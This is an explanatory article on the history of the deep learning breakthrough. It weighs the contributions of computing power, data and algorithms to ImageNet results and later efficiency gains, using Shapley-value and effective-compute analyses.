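# How much of the deep learning breakthrough came from computing power, data and better algorithms

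## The 2012 breakthrough and the claim that computing power explains it

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Around 2012 it overtook older techniques in image and speech recognition, and most well-known AI systems since then descend from it. Researchers had already worked on neural networks for decades, with modest practical results. By 2012 computers had become far faster, labelled datasets had grown from thousands of examples to millions, and researchers had better ways of building and training networks. How much of the gain came from each change is still disputed.

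The compute-bottleneck thesis, which is older than the 2012 breakthrough, is the claim that AI advanced slowly mainly because it lacked computing power, and advanced quickly once that power became available. The thesis also matters for predicting AI's future, because some forecasts extrapolate computing power and assume that capability will follow.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To classify a photograph, a computer feeds its pixel values into the first layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's prediction.

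The weights start out random, so the network's first guesses are no better than chance. To train the network, the computer runs a photograph with a known label through it and measures how far the scores are from the right answer. The computer then calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the error, using backpropagation, an efficient way of applying the chain rule of calculus to the whole network. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, a step called gradient descent, and repeats the process with more photographs. After many passes over the training examples, a good network can also classify photographs it was not trained on.

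In 2012, the usual design for images was the convolutional network. It applies the same small group of weights at every position in the picture, so an edge detector works in the corner as well as in the centre.

### Compute, data and algorithm

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the computing that went into well-known AI systems, names three inputs to progress: compute, data and algorithmic innovation. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) names the same three.

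Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is a total, whereas a processor's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, so a slow chip running for a year can deliver the same training compute as a fast one running for a day. Training compute can grow because the same amount of money buys more computing speed (hardware price-performance) or because developers spend more.

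Data means the training examples, including their number, their variety and the accuracy of their labels. Algorithm covers nearly everything else, including the arrangement of the layers, the function each unit applies, the rule for changing the weights and the techniques that stop a network from merely memorising its examples.

The contributions of computing power, data and algorithms are hard to separate. Data augmentation, which means training on flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of the same photographs, looks like a method because it adds no new photographs. But its effect resembles that of a larger dataset, and a network needs more passes, and therefore more computation, to benefit from it. A well-written software library gets more useful operations per second out of the same chip without changing the network's mathematics, so better programming is counted as computing power.

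Network size is the hardest factor to classify. A bigger network is easy to specify, and choosing its size is a design decision. But each extra weight requires more arithmetic and memory, and a large network trained on few examples tends to memorise them. A gain from size may therefore need all three inputs at once, and two researchers can attribute it to different inputs while agreeing on the facts.

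### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released in 2009. An annual contest followed in 2010, on a subset with 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they ran it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Every team received the same labelled training images, 1,281,167 of them in 2012, and had to label 100,000 test images whose answers the organisers kept back.

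Each photograph had one official label, although many showed several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the official label is among the model's first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which it is the first guess. The error rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The choice of measure did not change the ranking of the entries, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error.

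The winners of 2010 and 2011 used features that people had designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges in small patches of the image, and fed them to a fairly simple learned classifier. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet, with eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters. Its error was 16.4%, according to the table of winners in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The runner-up, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, about two points lower than the 2010 winner's. Pinecone's *AlexNet and ImageNet* gives AlexNet's lead over the runner-up as 9.8 percentage points.

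The team trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors, consumer cards made for video games. OpenAI estimated the training compute in two ways. One was to count operations. A single image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs on its way through the network. Each pair is two operations, the calculation of the weight changes brings the total to three times that of the forward pass, and training made 90 passes over 1.2 million images:

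0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶

OpenAI puts the result at about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (the rounded inputs multiply out to slightly more). The other method uses processor speed and training time. Two processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second, perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in 5.5 days at a third of that peak. A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, arrives at 6.5 × 10¹⁷ because it assumes a billion multiply-adds per image. These figures agree to within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for.

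The same chapter compares the graphics processor with an ordinary quad-core processor of the time, which ran at about an eighth of the speed and would have needed well over a month for the same training. A team could tolerate one run of that length, but the delay is a much more serious obstacle when it has to try many designs before finding a good one. The FLOP count of the final run does not include those trials.

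The field switched quickly to deep convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used these networks.

Speech recognition switched to deep networks in the same years. Its usual measure is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript as a percentage of the words spoken.

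### The compute-bottleneck thesis

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s, was an early champion of the thesis. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the standard machine of AI laboratories. Moravec estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each covering a million-pixel image. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He reduced this gap to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to the whole image. For intelligence as a whole he put the gap at about a million, and he gave it as a reason for the field's disappointing progress. He likened the problem to flight, where a weak engine requires a near-perfect design but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings afterwards.

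His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held the opposite view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy writing that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. A memo in McCarthy's files, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though it grants that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. It also argues that if speed were all that was missing, somebody could show that the program worked by running it over a weekend, since by Moravec's own numbers a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days.

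The objection is a good one against hand-written vision programs, but it is much weaker against programs that learn, because these must process a large training set many times before they can handle a new picture. AlexNet processed more than 100 million images during training, counting repeats. At a million operations per second, roughly the speed of a PDP-10, the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP required would have taken about 15,000 years. Moravec himself narrowed the claim in this direction in an essay called *Ripples and Puddles*. He wrote that the idea that only concepts are missing could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", given the volume of raw data in images and sound.

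Moravec (1998) also made a historical argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He observed that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second, because budgets shrank and a growing number of research groups each bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power per program doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work. He compared this with chess, where computer companies lent programmers their best machines throughout the three decades and programs kept improving.

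This correlation is suggestive, but Moravec chose the examples, and he credited the chess programs' rise partly to a handful of good ideas. His account of character recognition shows that gains in computing power and changes in method can be closely linked. Good programs of the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. When computers became about ten times faster, a different kind of method became worth using, and programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

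In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), turned that pattern into a general rule. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps only for a while, and that general methods that can use more computation win in the end. His examples came from chess, Go, speech and vision. In vision, researchers had spent years on edges and hand-designed features, but they dropped these in modern networks and kept little more than convolution.

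Sutton's claim differs somewhat from Moravec's. It concerns which methods work best as computation gets cheaper, and it depends on somebody finding those methods. He wrote that speech recognition progressed once computing was cheap and researchers had found a way to use it well, and he mentioned "huge training sets" in the same passage. A reader could accept all of *The Bitter Lesson* and still give much of the credit for the 2012 breakthrough to algorithms and data.

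### New methods, or large labelled datasets

One rival explanation is that new methods made the difference. AlexNet's units used a function called the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. According to Pinecone's article, a network with these units reached a 25% error rate six times faster than one with the usual function in a test on a smaller image collection. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Russakovsky and colleagues call dropout "novel" and list it with the efficient use of graphics processors in their description of the winning entry.

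The novelty of these methods is debatable. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) dates the rectified linear unit to 1969, backpropagation to 1970 and the first deep convolutional network to 1979, and lists a method related to dropout among work from the 1980s and 1990s. One of his sections is titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" Schmidhuber has long been involved in disputes over who invented what, and acknowledges that his history may seem to involve a conflict of interest. Even if all his dates are right, they don't show that anyone knew which methods to combine or how to make a deep network train reliably.

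The other rival account treats the data as the main cause. According to Pinecone's article, Li was unusual in 2006 in thinking that vision research needed bigger datasets more than better models, and few researchers cared about ImageNet when it was released. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010, while ImageNet's contest that year had about 1.46 million in 1,000. A network with 60 million parameters would have had little chance of learning anything general from the smaller set. *Introduction to Computer Vision* adds that progress also needed a shared contest in which everyone's results were comparable.

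In the 2010 and 2011 contests, teams already had more than 1.2 million training images, but their error rates stayed high, so the dataset alone cannot explain the drop in 2012. The use of a graphics processor cannot explain it alone either. The University of Amsterdam team that won the 2011 object-localisation task had trained its classifier on one, using hand-designed features, and no comparable drop followed. AlexNet differed from its runner-up in both its method and its use of computing power, so the gap between their scores does not show how much each contributed.

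### The breakthrough and the progress after it

What caused the breakthrough and what drove later progress are separate questions. In the contest, the breakthrough was the fall in the winning error from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012. Later progress cut it to 2.25% in 2017, well below the roughly 5% error of a trained person.

A factor can matter a great deal to the 2012 breakthrough and very little to the improvement that followed. AlexNet could hardly have existed without the labelled photographs it had, but more photographs explain none of the improvement from 2012 to 2014. The ImageNet contest's training set stayed the same over those years, and the 2014 winner, which had an error of 6.7%, used only the images provided.

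Another complication is that the breakthrough changed how much computing power researchers used. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems and found that it doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that, with no visible jump at the transition. The earlier trend is based on only 19 systems, but it roughly matches the ordinary improvement of chips, while the later trend is much too fast for chip improvement alone to explain. OpenAI attributes the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Much of that willingness presumably came from the success of deep learning, so the later growth in compute was partly a result of the breakthrough.

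Most published measurements cover the period after 2012. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, for example, measures how much less compute newer networks need to match AlexNet's accuracy. Such a measurement takes AlexNet's success as its starting point, so it doesn't show what made AlexNet possible.

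## What it means to give a factor a share of the credit

Estimates of what drove deep learning often give each factor a share of the credit, such as 60% for computing power and 40% for better methods. These shares are easy to interpret when each factor contributes separately, but much harder when the factors depend on each other. For example, training a large neural network requires both a fast processor and a training method that works at that size.

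An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that researchers measure an image classifier's error rate with and without more compute, and with and without better methods:

| | Old methods | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 30% | 27% |
| More compute | 28% | 15% |

Together the two changes cut the error by 15 percentage points. If the compute is added first, it removes 2 points and the methods then remove 13. If the methods are added first, they remove 3 points and the compute then removes 12. Compute's share is therefore 13% or 80% depending on the order, even though nobody disputes the four error rates.

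Testing the changes one at a time does not give shares that add up to the 15-point improvement. Adding each one alone to the old system accounts for only 5 points. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component from the finished system, overcounts. Removing the compute raises the error by 12 points and removing the methods raises it by 13, for a total of 25. Neither total matches because 10 of the 15 points appear only when both changes are present. If the error with both had been 25%, there would be no joint gain, and compute would get 2 points and methods 3, whichever was added first.

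People who assign credit often assume an order in which the factors were added, without stating it. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes an email about AlexNet from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. LeCun described the method as "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and attributed its success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs" (graphics processors). This account takes the network as given and adds the computing power last, so the computing power gets the credit. Someone who started from the Amsterdam team of 2011, which had a graphics processor but used hand-designed features, would add the network last and credit the method.

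### The Shapley value

One solution is to average each factor's gain over all the orders in which the factors can be added. In the example, compute gets (2 + 12) / 2 = 7 points and methods get (13 + 3) / 2 = 8. Each share is the factor's gain alone plus half of the 10 joint points.

This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For n factors, the contribution of factor j is

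C(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the improvement with only those factors in place. Three factors, such as compute, data and methods, can be added in six orders and have eight combinations. The gain from adding a factor has a weight of one third when the factor comes first, one third when it comes last, and one sixth in each of the two cases where exactly one other factor is already present.

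Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this decomposition combines. The contributions add up to the total. The order in which the factors are removed makes no difference. A factor that never changes the outcome gets no credit. Credit is linear in the outcome, so a factor's credit for the average of two error rates is the average of its credits for each. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, reached the same rule by replacing the last two conditions with one, roughly that a factor must not lose credit if its marginal gains stay the same or rise.

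These properties make the rule consistent, but splitting the joint gain evenly is still a convention that no measurement could confirm. The result also depends on how finely one divides the factors. Suppose the better methods in the example are really two techniques, neither of which has any effect without the other. As separate factors they get about 4.8 points each, and compute drops from 7 points to 5.3 even though the classifier hasn't changed, because three factors now share the 10 joint points. Audoly and colleagues describe an extension that keeps such techniques together as a group, but somebody still has to choose the groups.

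The calculation also requires an error rate for every combination, even those nobody tried at the time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, chose Shapley values because the credit would otherwise depend on the order in which the factors were substituted. They estimated the missing error rates from a formula fitted to published results, so the accuracy of their shares depends on the accuracy of that formula.

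Even with perfect data, a Shapley value does not show whether a factor was necessary. In a modified version of the invented example, either improvement alone cuts the error from 30% to 16%, and both together cut it to 15%. Each factor now gets 7.5 points, almost the same as before. But removing either one would raise the error by only one point, whereas in the original version it would undo most of the progress.

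Nor does it explain why a factor changed. Compute gets full credit even for the growth that deep learning's own success brought about.

The Shapley value is also a poor guide to funding. In the original example, a laboratory that already has the compute would gain 13 points from better methods, and one without it would gain only 3. Neither would gain the 8 points that the Shapley value assigns to methods. The Shapley value also leaves out what the improvements cost.

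### Contributions to change and necessary conditions

A factor can be necessary for a result and still get no credit for a change in that result, if the factor itself stayed the same. AlexNet could not have run without electricity, but the electricity supply was the same in 2010 and 2012, so it gets no credit for the fall in error between those years.

A factor's share of the credit therefore depends on the starting point. The ImageNet contest's training set was about as large in 2010 as in 2012, so data gets almost no credit for progress between those years. If the starting point is instead the earlier contests, which had much smaller training sets, data would probably get a large share of the credit for the same breakthrough. In Audoly and colleagues' formal version, the contributions add up to the difference from a reference case, which somebody has to choose.

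The compute-bottleneck thesis is a claim about what held the field back, not about shares of credit. In the original example, it could be true even though compute gets less than half of the credit, if the better methods had been known but unused for years, or if researchers could easily find them once they had fast machines to experiment on. With the same four error rates, it would be false if the compute had been available for years and finding the methods had taken a rare insight.

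### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

To compare better methods with more compute, researchers often express both in the same unit. Let E_old(C) be the error of the old method when it trains with C operations, and E_new(C) the error of the new one. The compute-equivalent gain G is the factor that satisfies

E_old(G × C) = E_new(C)

If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the error that the new method reaches with 10¹⁸, the gain is 100. Effective compute is then

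effective compute = G × C

In this case it is 10²⁰ FLOP, although the computer performed only 10¹⁸. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, uses the same definition in its newsletter and explains it with a graph of capability against training compute, in which a better method shifts the curve to the left. Its definition covers better training data as well as better algorithms, so the gain includes some of what other researchers would count as data.

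If the gain builds up at a steady rate, one can restate it as a halving time, the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. A 100-fold gain over eight years is about 6.6 halvings, or one about every 14 months.

The definition yields a single number only if the horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the same everywhere. Some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones, so their gain depends on the size of the run. If the old method never reaches the new method's error, perhaps because it has run out of training examples, the gain is infinite.

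Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice of target can change the result about tenfold. An easy target makes algorithmic progress look small, because early models can get close to it just by using more compute. Early models might need an astronomical amount of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms look responsible for nearly everything. In their fitted model of image classification, the compute needed to reach a top-1 accuracy of 60% halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months.

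### How the choice of unit changes the shares

Suppose training compute grows 10,000-fold while better methods bring a compute-equivalent gain of 100. Effective compute then grows a millionfold. The base-10 logarithms are 4 for compute, 2 for methods and 6 for the total, so compute gets two thirds of the credit. The order in which the two factors are counted makes no difference here, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

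This share describes the growth of effective compute, however, and a reader may care more about accuracy. To convert one into the other, one needs to know how the error falls as effective compute grows. The following curves are invented, and all of them start from an error of 40% and end at 5%:

| How the error falls | Methods alone (100×) | Compute alone (10,000×) | Both (1,000,000×) | Compute's Shapley share |
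|---|---|---|---|---|
| It halves with every 100-fold increase | 20% | 10% | 5% | 64% |
| It falls only between 100× and 10,000× | 40% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| It falls only beyond 10,000× | 40% | 40% | 5% | 50% |

Measured in logarithms, compute's share is two thirds in every row. The Shapley share is close to that figure on the smooth curve, but even there, using a single order of substitution would give compute between 43% and 86%, depending on the order chosen.

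Grace argues that progress slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. If a chess program keeps doubling in speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its playing strength rises roughly linearly. Grace suggests that in machine translation, a percentage point of accuracy is worth much more to users at around 90% than at around 30%.

The choice of measure does not always matter so much. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis using log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead of accuracy, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. No share changed by more than three percentage points. But accuracy and log-odds both measure the outcome, so shares of effective compute could still differ from both.

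Compute's share can combine two different developments. If the 10,000-fold growth in compute came from a 100-fold improvement in hardware price-performance and a 100-fold increase in spending, then cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better methods each account for a third of the total in logarithms. Computing power would then explain two thirds of the total, but it would be wrong to credit all of that to faster chips. Budgets were hardly an obstacle to AlexNet's final run, which used two consumer graphics cards, but they drove much of the later growth in compute.

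### Running old programs on new machines

In some older fields, researchers have separated the effects of hardware and software by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones, or at least old and new programs on the same machine.

One such field is linear programming, which means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when all the costs and limits are linear formulas. In mixed-integer problems, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran one old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern processor, and found an average hardware speed-up of about 20. They then ran the best solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the modern machine. The new ones were about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer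 problems. Multiplied by the hardware speed-up, these give total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000. Measured in logarithms, hardware's share of the total is 58% for linear problems and 43% for mixed-integer ones.

These factors cover only the problems that the old solvers could finish. In a 2017 collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues left them out of the speed-up figure because the result would have depended on the time limit. Counting each failure as a finish exactly at the limit gives a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

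More computing power would have helped the old solvers only a little. They took between two hours and a day on only 14 problems, so few problems were just out of reach. Koch and colleagues conclude that making whole classes of problems solvable requires better algorithms. They declined to divide the credit among individual techniques, partly because some techniques help each other. For example, one step may remove variables, which lets another remove more. Other techniques overlap, so when researchers switch one off, the rest make up part of the loss.

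Over a different period, the balance between software and hardware looks similar, but the speed-ups are far larger. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) reports that better software made mixed-integer solvers 580,000 times faster between 1991 and 2013, and that hardware became about 320,000 times faster over nearly the same years, so the two gains are almost equal in logarithms. The software gain is equivalent to 83% a year, compared with the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues report for the two decades after 2001. Part of that gap may be real, but the choice of test problems could also explain much of it.

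Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, filled in all four combinations for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They gave each solver 900 seconds per problem on a set of 200 problems. The best solver in each combination solved this many:

| | Solvers of 1996–2003 | Solvers of 2016–2019 |
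|---|---|---|
| Computer of 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer of 2019 | 93 | 195 |

New hardware alone added 20 problems and new solvers alone added 33, but together they added 122. More than half of the gain required both, as in the invented example. The Shapley values are 54.5 problems for hardware and 67.5 for solvers, or 45% and 55%. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, though they warn that other problem sets might give a different result.

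The best old solver depended on the machine. On the 1999 computer, Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems, the most of any old solver, while siege, from 2003, solved only 37. On the 2019 computer, siege solved 93 and Grasp 76. A method can therefore look poor until there is hardware that suits it, which is close to the compute-bottleneck thesis about neural networks.

The same complication affects chess. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposes two tests. The first measures how little computing power the new program needs to beat the old program running on its original hardware. The second measures how much the old program would need to beat the new one running on modern hardware. In Christiano's illustration, the new program needs 1% of the old machine's computing power, a gain of 100, while the old program needs 10,000 times the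 new machine's. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong forum post, the modern program Stockfish on a 1994 home computer matches the rating of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. The post estimates the algorithmic gain at roughly a factor of 100, but this comparison matches only Christiano's first test, on old hardware.

Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which predicts the chance of winning from the difference between two ratings. She attributed roughly half of that gain to hardware, though the evidence was very noisy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a later analysis by Tom Adamczewski that found hardware about twice as important as software.

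Across the six domains in Grace's survey, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would give algorithms between a third and a half of the total. Their share was about half for both Go programs and physics simulations. For factoring large numbers, the split was unclear, since the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year while the computing power behind it rose ten-thousand-fold. Grace warns that people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast, and suspects that whoever compiled the physics examples chose them to show large software gains. For machine learning, the survey's summary gives no hardware share, but it reports steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy over recent decades, with faster progress lately on some vision tasks.

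## Retraining newer networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers by giving them the same problems on the same machine. Neural networks can be compared in a similar way, by training old and new ones to the same accuracy and counting the operations each needs. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the first such measurement for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

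### The 44-fold reduction

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, first trained their own copy of AlexNet and made its top-5 accuracy of 79.1% the target. AlexNet's contest entry had scored higher, at 83.6%, but Hernandez and Brown tested networks on a single central crop of each picture, a stricter test than the one in some of the original papers.

They then trained open-source versions of later networks on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, mostly with the suggested settings, and noted how many epochs (passes over the training set) each network needed to match the target. They calculated compute as

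FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations to process an image. Tripling that to include the weight changes, and counting every training image over 90 epochs, gives a total of 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, takes 0.39 billion operations per image and needed only four epochs to match AlexNet's accuracy, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the same calculation. OpenAI's earlier figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷, is higher, apparently because it counts each multiply-add pair as two operations instead of one. The ratio between the networks is the same under either counting method.

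A 44-fold reduction in computation over seven years is about five and a half halvings, and Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months. They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, better methods then account for about 61% of the combined gain in efficiency, and better chips for 39%. Data contributed nothing to this gain, because every network trained on the same photographs.

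The figure describes the most efficient network at each date, and many newer networks did much worse. VGG-11, from 2014, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to match it. ResNet-50, a very influential network from 2015, needed a little less than half of AlexNet's compute. The networks that set a new record were these:

| Network | Year | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total reduction |
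|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Each total is the product of the two factors before it, apart from rounding. GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per epoch as AlexNet but needed one-eleventh as many epochs. ShuffleNet, a network for mobile phones, needed less computation mostly because it did less arithmetic per epoch.

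Hernandez and Brown call the reduction in epochs "data efficiency", which can mislead because EfficientNet was still trained on all 1.28 million photographs, four times each. The result shows that newer networks need fewer repetitions, not that they could have learned from a much smaller collection.

### Which methods produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown credit several methods. Batch normalisation rescales the values that pass between layers to keep them in a steady range during training. Its inventors reported that, with it, matching the accuracy of a network called Inception took 14 times fewer operations. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the network failed to learn, though they suspect more careful starting weights would have helped. Both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet also use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

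Another method is sparsity, leaving out many of the connections between units. Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least the 4.3-fold gain of GoogLeNet, which leaves a factor of 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's gain for batch normalisation and residual connections. They also shrank a ResNet-50 to suit the fairly easy target of AlexNet's accuracy, which made it 2.1 times more efficient. EfficientNet's designers used a program to search for a good arrangement of layers, and the result was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet.

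These attributions are rough. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations and otherwise relied on indirect evidence, including what the inventors of each network credited, and they point out that inventors have an incentive to emphasise whatever is new. The factors also can't simply be multiplied to get the total gain. Multiplying batch normalisation's factor of 14 by sparsity's 4.3 gives 60, which is more than the whole gain up to 2018, although the 14 comes from a different accuracy target.

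A later experiment suggests one reason. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, combined techniques to speed up training on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. One technique sets the starting weights so that most layers at first pass part of their input through unchanged. Adding it to an early version cut training from 21 epochs to 18, and removing it from the finished version raised training from 9.9 epochs to 12.8. It saved about three epochs both times, but the speedup was 1.17-fold in the early version and 1.29-fold in the finished one. All but one of the techniques tested this way behaved similarly. The compute-equivalent gain from a single technique therefore depends on which other techniques are already in place, much like the shares of credit in the invented example.

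### How much the result depends on the set-up

The target was the accuracy that AlexNet had at the end of its training, when it was hardly improving. After 62 of its 90 epochs it had already reached 78.8%. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if the original team had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, which would lengthen the halving time by less than two months.

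The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, had a larger effect. AlexNet's training schedule kept the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it to a tenth. With such a schedule, many newer networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which often made the newer networks two to four times more efficient. Counting this gain is legitimate because a smooth schedule is a change of method, but a team in 2012 could have made the same change to AlexNet, and the comparison omits any benefit AlexNet would have had from it. That benefit might have been small, since the smooth schedule made no meaningful difference to the other networks' final accuracy, and AlexNet's target was its own final accuracy.

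Other choices probably made the measured reduction too small. AlexNet was the only network tuned for this level of accuracy, while the newer ones were designed for much higher accuracy and passed the target early in training. Hernandez and Brown also believe their copy of AlexNet had better starting weights than the original.

The figures for EfficientNet came from its designers rather than from retraining. Without EfficientNet, the gain is 25-fold by 2018, almost the same rate per year as with it included. The total omits the compute for the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design and for the trial runs behind all the other networks.

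The choice of target accuracy is a more general problem. Hernandez and Brown made a quick check with a harder target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They report that a slightly larger EfficientNet reached it with 10 times less compute than ResNet-50, which means the compute needed halved every 17 months. This check is much less solid than the main result, because in the table of records OpenAI published alongside the paper, the compute figures for the two networks differ by a factor of 23 rather than 10.

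In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate halving times of 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy target of 60%, 7.5 months for 70%, 6.7 for 80%, 5.4 for 84% and 0.67 for 88%. The estimates are fairly stable over most of the range and fall sharply only near the top. The best models without extra training data reached only about 87%, so the 88% estimate is at the edge of what the fitted formula can describe. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, well within the stable part of the range.

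Erdil and Besiroglu estimate an overall halving time of about nine months, and they give the easy target as one reason Hernandez and Brown's is longer. That explanation does not fit their appendix, in which even the 60% target gives a halving time of less than eight months. Their other reason is that graphics-processor software improved greatly, which Hernandez and Brown may have missed because they ran old and new networks with the same modern software. The disagreement may also be mostly noise. Epoch AI notes that the uncertainty range of the newer estimate, 4 to 25 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

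### Translation and games

In other tasks, compute requirements seemed to fall faster. For these, Hernandez and Brown relied mainly on published training figures instead of retraining the systems. In 2014 a translation system called Seq2Seq used an estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Three years later the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, matched its English-to-French quality about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The reduction is

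4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

which means a halving time of about six months. A similar calculation for GNMT, Google's translation system of 2016, gives a ninefold reduction in one year.

The figure of 61 probably overstates the Transformer's advantage, because the Seq2Seq result came from an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble multiplies the training compute for a modest gain in quality, so a single Seq2Seq network would have used less compute and performed slightly worse.

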